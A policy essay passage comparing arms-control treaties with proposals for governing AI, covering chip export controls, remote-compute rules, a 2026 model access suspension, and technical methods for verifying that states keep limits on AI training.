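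Supporters expected the bans to make the weapons unacceptable even to outsiders, and American conduct is the best evidence that this happened. The United States stopped producing the banned mines in 1997 and has not used them since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single mine-laying munition in Afghanistan in 2002. It last used cluster munitions on a large scale in Iraq in 2003, and Textron, the last American company making them, ended production in 2016 after orders fell and investors objected. Trade in the banned mines almost ended, and the number of governments laying them fell from more than a dozen in the late 1990s to two or three a year in the 2010s.

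The treaties probably explain only part of this. The United States suspended mine exports in 1992, five years before the ban, and it fought most of its later wars against insurgents, when minefields would have slowed its own patrols. South Korea kept its mines along the border with the North because it still expected to need them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a much harder test of these limits. Russian forces laid mines on a vast scale and used cluster munitions from the start. Ukraine, a party to the Mine Ban Treaty but not to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, used both weapons. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions from July 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines in November 2024. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled President Biden's limits on American mine use. The peacetime restraint of states outside the treaties had been a poor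 guide to what they would do or supply in a major land war.

The war also changed some members' minds. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and said they might need mines to slow an invasion. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although other parties dispute its right to do so during a war. Most members have stayed. By the end of 2023, the parties to the cluster munitions convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million weapons.

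### How the five cases compare

| Case | Did the outsider change its conduct? | For how long? | Could anyone tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Yes: no confirmed explosion by the United States, Russia or China since 1996 | About 30 years, under strain since 2023 | Yes, above about 500 tonnes; often not below |
| India and the suppliers | Partly: inspections and export controls, but a growing arsenal | Since 2008 | Yes at inspected facilities, but not at military ones |
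| China and missile exports | Mostly for complete missiles, much less for parts | Since the mid-1990s, with repeated disputes | Sometimes, mainly through American intelligence |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Yes: both sides removed thousands of warheads | Over 30 years for American ground weapons; Russia's record is disputed | Only in part; nobody verified destruction |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | The United States largely did; Russia did not | About 20 to 30 years, until the war in Ukraine | Usually, from remains on the battlefield |

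Restraint by states outside a treaty depended more on how much they wanted the weapon than on how easily others could check their conduct. Russia laid mines in Ukraine even though they were easy to detect. The American withdrawals of 1991 lasted for decades without inspection because the army no longer wanted the weapons. Restraint lasted longest where states had little use for what they gave up, and it weakened when a war or a new rival made the weapon valuable again.

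Detecting violations mattered more once states no longer trusted each other. The test ban and the 1991 withdrawals both led to accusations of cheating, but only the test ban had an international monitoring network whose data other governments could examine. With those data, they could rule out a large Chinese explosion in June 2020, but not a small one. No comparable record exists for Russia's tactical warheads, so thirty-five years after the withdrawals, governments still rely on estimates that differ by a factor of two.

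Outside pressure also worked better when the states applying it could renew or withdraw what they offered. China tightened its missile rules in stages as the United States imposed and lifted sanctions. India received a lasting exemption all at once and has made few further concessions on its weapons.

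## Which of these lessons carry over to AI, given its geography and resources?

Diplomats have used the Antarctic Treaty as a model several times, each time changing its inspection rules or scope to suit what states already owned or wanted in the new place. Lessons from the poles, the seabed and nuclear trade need similar changes before they can apply to AI.

### Copies of the Antarctic Treaty

American officials accepted strict terms in Antarctica partly because the continent was isolated. Musto writes in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (2019) that the Eisenhower administration liked the treaty because it seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks. Others hoped it would influence those talks. Argentina's delegation praised the treaty's "precedents of historical significance", and the chief American negotiator, Herman Phleger, later told Congress that it was a precedent for disarmament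 and the law of space.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies in almost the same words as the Antarctic Treaty. The United States wanted the same right as in Antarctica to inspect anything at any time. The Soviet Union replied that unannounced visits would be unsafe, so inspections have to be reciprocal and agreed in advance. The treaty's scope is also narrower, since it bans nuclear weapons in orbit but allows military satellites and gives nobody the right to inspect them. Both countries were already using such satellites to photograph each other's territory.

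In the talks on the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military activity, as in Antarctica. The United States argued that banning only nuclear weapons would be easier to enforce and would still deal with the greatest threat. A full ban could also have outlawed the American listening devices that tracked Soviet submarines from the ocean floor. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 therefore covers only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, outside a 12-mile coastal zone.

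Latin American governments banned nuclear weapons from their region in 1967. According to Musto, their diplomats dismissed the Antarctic Treaty as having done this only for an area "of eternal snow", whereas their own treaty covered a densely populated one. These governments had armies and wanted the option of nuclear power. They did not restrict conventional weapons, relied on the IAEA to check civilian nuclear facilities, and gave foreign observers no general right to go wherever they liked.

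Nobody has managed to create even a modified version of the Antarctic Treaty for the Arctic. Musto points out that the region includes Russian and American territory and that both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled its waters for decades. An Arctic version would have to remove weapons that are already there, which the Antarctic Treaty did not have to do because the continent had none.

In each case, states accepted less inspection or a narrower ban where they had more to protect. AI developers have commercial secrets and some military customers, so AI today is more like the seabed in 1971 than Antarctica in 1959. The Seabed Treaty suggests banning only the most dangerous use of AI and leaving other uses unrestricted.

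### A technology without a region

The polar agreements cover areas with fixed borders, which make it fairly clear which states have a natural claim to take part. The five Arctic coastal states, for example, could identify themselves by their coastlines on the Arctic Ocean.

AI development takes place at physical sites, most of them in the United States, but it is not confined to one region. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The UN panel's figure of 15% for China covers only the 500 largest AI supercomputers.

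The American share is still growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site Yam News' *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful. The gap is even larger at the biggest sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, including those under construction, were in China in July 2026. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

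The chips for these sites come mainly from Taiwan. One company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Factories in Taiwan also do nearly all of the packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the memory. TSMC began production at an American plant in 2025, but La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* notes that the technology and expertise remain with TSMC.

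It is difficult to decide who should negotiate an agreement on AI chips. An agreement between the United States and China would leave out Taiwan, which makes most of them, but China claims Taiwan as its own territory and would refuse to sign a treaty with it as a state. Some Pacific fisheries commissions have avoided the same problem by admitting Taiwan as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei. A chip agreement could copy this arrangement, although Beijing has far more at stake in chips than in fishing.

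*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many of these machines remotely, so the location of a data centre also doesn't determine who uses it. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was legally using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud provider, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. China could therefore accept a strict limit on data centres in its own territory while its companies trained models abroad.

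Several governments can have a claim to regulate the same machine. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. It uses Nvidia chips, so American export rules apply. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), American agencies suspect that Megaspeed also diverted advanced chips to China, and Singapore and Malaysia have been investigating whether companies illegally sent servers or chips onward.

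Models are even harder to tie to a place than chips. A trained model can be copied as quickly as any large file. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), people in any country can keep running their copies after the developer withdraws it. An Antarctica-style zone free of frontier AI could keep out large data centres but not models trained elsewhere.

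### How much money is already involved

Antarctica had little economic value in 1959, and no company had ever fished commercially in the central Arctic Ocean when ten parties agreed not to allow it. By contrast, companies were spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and equipment by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

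The investment also grows quickly compared with the usual pace of diplomacy. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in the two years that states have given themselves to draft rules on autonomous weapons. Each year of talks therefore adds investors who would lose money from a limit.

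A limit that treated China and the United States alike would cost American companies far more in lost sales, because China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. American companies would therefore have a stronger reason to lobby against it, even if their government came to favour it.

It is too late for states to agree to ban frontier AI before anyone has invested in it, but not too late for some particular uses. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is one example. Other uses that are dangerous but not yet profitable would also be good candidates. They are hard to find early enough, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

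### Is a chip like uranium?

Many proposals for AI governance borrow from nuclear agreements, which control materials instead of territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both turn a scarce input into something powerful and need large, expensive facilities. Belfield estimates that the largest possible training run in 2030 would need a data centre using 5 gigawatts, as much electricity as a city of a million people.

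Chips may be even easier to control at the source. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI chip supply chain. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot simply stockpile them and leave the agreement. Chip suppliers would keep the kind of leverage nuclear suppliers largely gave up when they granted India its permanent exemption.

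AI chips have far more civilian users than nuclear material does. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. The same chips run online shops, advertising and scientific research, so a broad limit on chips would affect many companies that will never train a dangerous model. Belfield would limit only the most advanced data-centre chips, which make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. This would exempt phones and laptops but still affect the many ordinary businesses that rent advanced chips.

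Chips also become more useful as algorithms and training data improve. The IAEA has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability isn't fixed. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Its developers achieved this mainly by selecting and cleaning the training data.

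Regulators have often used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for giving a training run extra scrutiny. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold using 6.25 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth as many. To keep supervising that ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold every year and oversee more companies. Belfield instead expects the threshold to rise, so that it covers only the few largest models. This keeps the burden small but gives up control over abilities that were at the frontier a few years earlier.

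#### The critics and a reply

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the objections to doing so. Critics say that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI software is also hard to detect and changes quickly, and governments disagree about its dangers in a way they did not about the bomb after Hiroshima.

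Even supporters of chip controls accept some of this. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no close nuclear equivalent. They therefore borrow only the general idea of controlling a scarce input.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when its subjects differ. Nuclear history offers a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments have seriously considered very ambitious plans. One was the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became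 possible only once the two superpowers were equally vulnerable and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading.

The review makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but a weaker one for copying nuclear institutions. It selected works that already used the nuclear comparison, so it cannot show whether aviation or banking would offer more useful lessons. Its account of the Baruch Plan applies directly to AI, because China has the same suspicion about limits agreed now that the Soviet Union had about the plan.

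### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

Belfield's main proposal for trade in chips is a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that follow agreed safety rules. A new international AI agency would write those rules and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. A state that failed the checks would lose access to new chips until it complied.

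Belfield suggests building the agreement in four steps:

- **Registry:** Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and companies report every transfer. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
- **Chain of custody:** The last recorded holder of a missing chip is responsible for it, and auditors make random checks.
- **Hardware features:** Manufacturers build in security functions, such as a way to confirm a chip's location.
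- **Conditional access:** Members stop selling to states outside the safety system.

Access to chips, like the customs credential planned for Pax Silica, is a benefit that members can deny to outsiders, but chip access would depend on following safety rules. The agreement also needs only a handful of supplier states to begin. Belfield expects them to join because they would not want to regulate their own companies while an unregulated "compute haven" attracted business, much as tax havens do.

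Belfield anticipates three objections: that the agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chip production, divide the world into states with and without access, and antagonise China. Countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent having to ask permission. But existing American controls already have most of these effects, and Belfield argues that the new agreement would at least give China a way to regain access.

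Events since 2024 have weakened part of this argument. Belfield described smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI now estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

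Belfield's other prediction, that China would need years to replace foreign chips, has held up better. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

The proposal also assumed that the United States would regulate its own developers, which was government policy in 2024 but no longer is. A government that will not let an international agency inspect its own companies cannot easily demand inspections as a condition of supplying chips. Belfield also acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to train a model across many scattered sites, would make controlling chips much less useful.

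### American restrictions in practice

In 2026 the United States, acting alone, restricted access to both chips and models without any of the safety conditions in Belfield's plan.

#### Chips and rented computing power

For years, American rules controlled the sale of chips but not the rental of their computing power. The Commerce Department had advised companies that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. In mid-November, the department released a new rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a significant change in policy.

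The rule requires a licence if a supplier knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and also covers access by companies from about twenty other listed countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia would be at least 48 times the threshold if each were as powerful as an H100.

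The rule still applies after chips are sold, because they can serve a new customer without moving. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a data centre that already owns the chips must get permission before it starts giving Chinese companies this much access. A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary, because the rule depends on where the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule also covers data centres that train models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products in an online shop.

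The rule took effect on 19 November and gave existing providers 90 days to get a licence, so nobody yet knows how well it works. Enforcement will depend on data centres abroad finding out who owns their customers. It would help if data centres in Malaysia had to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, as the country's trade minister said earlier that month they would. It is also unclear whether the department has the legal power to control rentals. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported a bill to give it that power, apparently because it thought a new law was necessary.

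The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments monthly. Singapore faces the new restrictions despite being a member of Pax Silica. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which have signed the WAICO agreement, now have another reason to buy Chinese chips, although China may have few to spare.

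The United States still allows some chip sales to China. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wanted to build its own supply. If this is right, access to chips is a weaker incentive than Belfield assumed, because China may turn down better chips to avoid depending on a government that could cut it off.

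#### Eighteen days without a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Fable 5 was open to the public, and Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

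To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

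Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government first let selected organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models and report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). In effect, the government used export controls to get safety commitments from a domestic company, although it had ruled out mandatory licensing.

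The episode shows that a government can cut off a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's own systems, much faster than it can recover a chip or a shipment of uranium. But the order applied to allies and rivals alike. British users lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. Governments that rely on American models now have a reason to want an alternative, and an open-weight model is the safest choice because no foreign government can switch it off. Using access as leverage too often could therefore push users towards models that are much harder to control.

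### Which lessons hold?

The last polar lesson, setting aside the main dispute, does not carry over to AI. The Antarctic Treaty froze territorial claims, but no clause could freeze a lead in AI, because that lead depends on what a country's models can do rather than on a legal right. A country that trained a better model during an agreement would still have it when the agreement ended.

Norway and the Soviet Union are a more useful example because they managed the fish in the Barents Sea together while still disputing their border there. The United States and China are trying something similar with their incident channel, though they have not settled their dispute over chips.

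| Lesson | Where it worked | Does it hold for AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical scope | Arctic science and Barents Sea fish | Yes | Engineers can compare testing methods and incident reports without exchanging models |
| Early bans | Central Arctic fishing | In altered form | Too late for frontier AI as a whole, but possible for uses on which nobody yet depends |
| Setting aside the main dispute | Antarctic claims and the Barents Sea | In altered form | Rivals can cooperate while disagreeing about chips, but they cannot freeze the lead itself |
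| Supplier control | Nuclear exports and, in part, missile exports | In altered form | Chips have few suppliers, but smuggling, rentals and better algorithms weaken the controls |
| Open inspection | Antarctica | No | Data centres contain secrets, so visits agreed in advance, as in the Outer Space Treaty, are more realistic |
| A zone with fixed borders | Antarctica and the central Arctic Ocean | No | Customers can rent computing power abroad, and models can cross any border |

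## How could rival states check each other's AI development?

Neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other's inspectors the free access to its data centres that the Antarctic Treaty allows at research stations. Verification, the gathering of evidence on whether another state keeps its promises, will therefore depend on how much access each side accepts. A state can observe data centres by satellite without permission, but it needs permission to send inspectors, and the most revealing checks require equipment inside the data centre.

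In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into finding undeclared data centres, tracking new chips, and making sure that declared chips do only what an agreement permits. The eight proposals they compared focus mostly on declared chips. This is a weakness, because inspectors who cannot find undeclared sites see only the chips that a state chooses to show them.

### Watching from outside

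A state can search for a rival's data centres without the rival's help, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, known as national technical means. Cooling equipment makes a large data centre easier to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips give off about 10 megawatts of heat. The chips would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but removing the heat takes a row of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside such a small building would be unusual.

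In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested whether a program could identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only four of those. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records can help a state find a rival's data centres, because a data centre's consumption is high and almost constant, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns, so the records only narrow the search. To get the records, a foreign government would need the local power company's help or a spy inside it. A data centre that generates its own power would not appear in them.

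Sales records cover more chips but are less useful for locating them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough but high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

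A determined state could also build data centres where satellites cannot see them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible. The best time to detect it would be during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain, and its construction could pass for ordinary digging, but it might be easier to detect once it was running.

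Outside observation does not require the other side to reveal anything, but using the findings can expose how a government got them. Publishing a satellite image shows how good the satellite is, and quoting an informant may identify that person. If the government keeps its evidence secret, other states can't judge its accusations, as happened with American claims about Chinese missile parts.

### A training run that shrinks every year

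Many proposed agreements would limit the largest training runs. Suppose a developer plans a run at the common regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts. Satellites should easily find a site that size.

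*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given result about sixfold a year. The table shows what that rate would mean for a 90-day training run producing an equally capable model.

| Years after the first run | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
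| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 890 | 1.3 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW |

After one year, the site would already be too small for satellites to detect reliably. After three, the chips would fit in two shipping containers. The sixfold rate is an estimate and may not continue or apply equally to every ability. Developers at the frontier will keep building large sites to train better models, so states will still be able to follow the frontier by satellite. But they will lose track of abilities that were at the frontier a year or two earlier, some of which may be dangerous.

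A limit fixed at 10²⁶ operations would therefore become six times looser in one year. To keep it equally strict, the parties would have to lower it to 1.7 × 10²⁵ and look for much smaller sites.

Some capable models already use less training compute than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were below it, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

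The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set widely different limits on training runs, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest proposal, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This limit would remain effective for years as training runs need less computing power, but satellites could not detect violations.

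Even with today's algorithms, a cheater could use smaller facilities by spreading a training run over more time or more sites. Over a full year, the original run needs only about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. Split across seven sites for 90 days, it needs about 4,600 chips and 6.4 megawatts at each, though the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for about twenty such runs at once.

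### Visits, gates and people

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Their *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists the available methods and estimates how soon each could work. In the simplest, governments declare their data centres, and foreign inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. This could start as soon as governments agreed to it. Data centres already use security cameras, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, and inspectors could also check new buildings for hidden rooms.

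Inspectors can sometimes monitor a site from outside. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet medium-range missiles, American inspectors stayed at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at a data centre's gate would have a harder job, because a person can carry a chip in a bag, though smuggling out the thousands needed for a large training run would take many trips.

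Rival states could count each other's chips to learn how much computing power each has and when it gets more. A list of the sites that hold the chips would also be useful to anyone planning to attack them. Counting chips would not reveal how the models work, so governments might accept it more readily than a search of the computers.

#### A meter on the power cable

Inspectors could tell whether a data centre's chips are training a model by putting a meter on the building's power cable. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Chips answering users' questions don't have this steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows the rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The method needs a meter that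 takes at least two readings a second.

In simulations, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, while raising a false alarm for 1% of permitted work. Of eight ways to hide the training, only extreme changes in the amount of work in each cycle defeated the meter. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs.

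In small experiments, an operator using the successful trick to hide training also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model. If the same increase applied to large models, the 32,000-chip run would need between 62,000 and 118,000 chips. Nobody has shown that it would. The power readings also came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger the alarm too, so a government would need to investigate before accusing anyone.

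#### Asking the people who work there

A large secret project needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking many kinds of promise. These methods also work when a violation leaves few physical traces. An Iranian exile group revealed the uranium enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it to inspectors.

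The hard part of relying on insiders to report violations is protecting them. A Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret training run could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American engineer who told Beijing might be too. An agreement would have to make such reports legal, offer a safe way to send them and perhaps let the person's family emigrate. Interviews also risk revealing more sensitive information than counting chips does, because an engineer who knows about a violation probably knows valuable methods as well. Smaller projects are harder to detect this way because fewer people know about them.

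Verifying restrictions on research would depend even more on people, because a better training method may start as a few pages of mathematics and need little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could use inspectors to monitor a ban on work that advances frontier AI. It leaves open which research would be banned. That choice matters because research that makes models cheaper to run could also make them cheaper to train.

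### Equipment inside the data centre

#### Sensors on the chips' power supply

A sensor close to the chip gives a much clearer signal than a meter outside the building. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test with a magnetic probe clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and unrelated computing with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways. For three of the four, a detector that had not seen that disguise before still caught at least 99% of the training.

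*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes software that learns only what permitted work looks like in a GPU's supply current and raises an alarm at anything else, so no one has to guess how a rival might cheat. In a test on one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

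But inspectors have to make the first recording on the operator's chips, and Kimpson found that the operator can spoil it. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of permitted work stopped the software from detecting one kind of hidden training. The software still recognised ordinary training, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the chips closely during that first recording.

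These prototypes expose little about a model, since they record only electric current. They were tested in conditions very different from those in a frontier data centre. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector, whereas a government would.

#### Recorders on the network

Another way to check a data centre is to record everything that enters and leaves it. Companies would never hand over this traffic, which includes customers' questions and perhaps the model itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the other side only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The code changes if anyone alters the data, but it does not reveal the data's contents.

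The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility where both sides can check it without the verifier reading it. If an operator falsifies one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

Both sides also need to trust the recorder. In this design, splitters in the optical cables let the operator see every signal that goes to the verifier, so the recorder cannot secretly send out the company's data. The recorder also changes the timing and the unused parts of each message, where an operator could hide information. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The recorder would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out over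 the cables, but it would not prevent the run itself. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk.

Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler restriction on the network. Chips training a large model together must exchange far more data than chips generating text for users. Inspectors could leave connections fast within groups of, say, 128 chips and make the links between groups very slow. The data centre could still serve customers, but its groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need only small changes to existing technology, but it would also stop permitted training runs.

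#### Devices on the chips themselves

A chip could also report its location by replying to servers at known places, which would time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. However, the reply needs a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

More ambitious proposals put a guarantee processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does, block forbidden work or stop it from connecting to other chips. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But they found that most methods in their catalogue needed years of further research.

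Chinese officials would hardly trust an American device that can switch off their chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side supply its own guarantee processor and that the chip run only if both agree. Two nested enclosures could protect the processors. In their example, costs rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which governments might accept to avoid having to trust each other's factories.

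They would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with the 5,400 chips needed for the smaller run in the table above, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. Stealing a trained model may take only one altered chip, and the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it. The system would therefore be better at stopping secret training than at stopping theft.

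### What should an agreement limit?

The physical checks mostly measure computing power, which is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is

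−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ,

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A perfect predictor would score 0, but no model can reach that because text is partly unpredictable.

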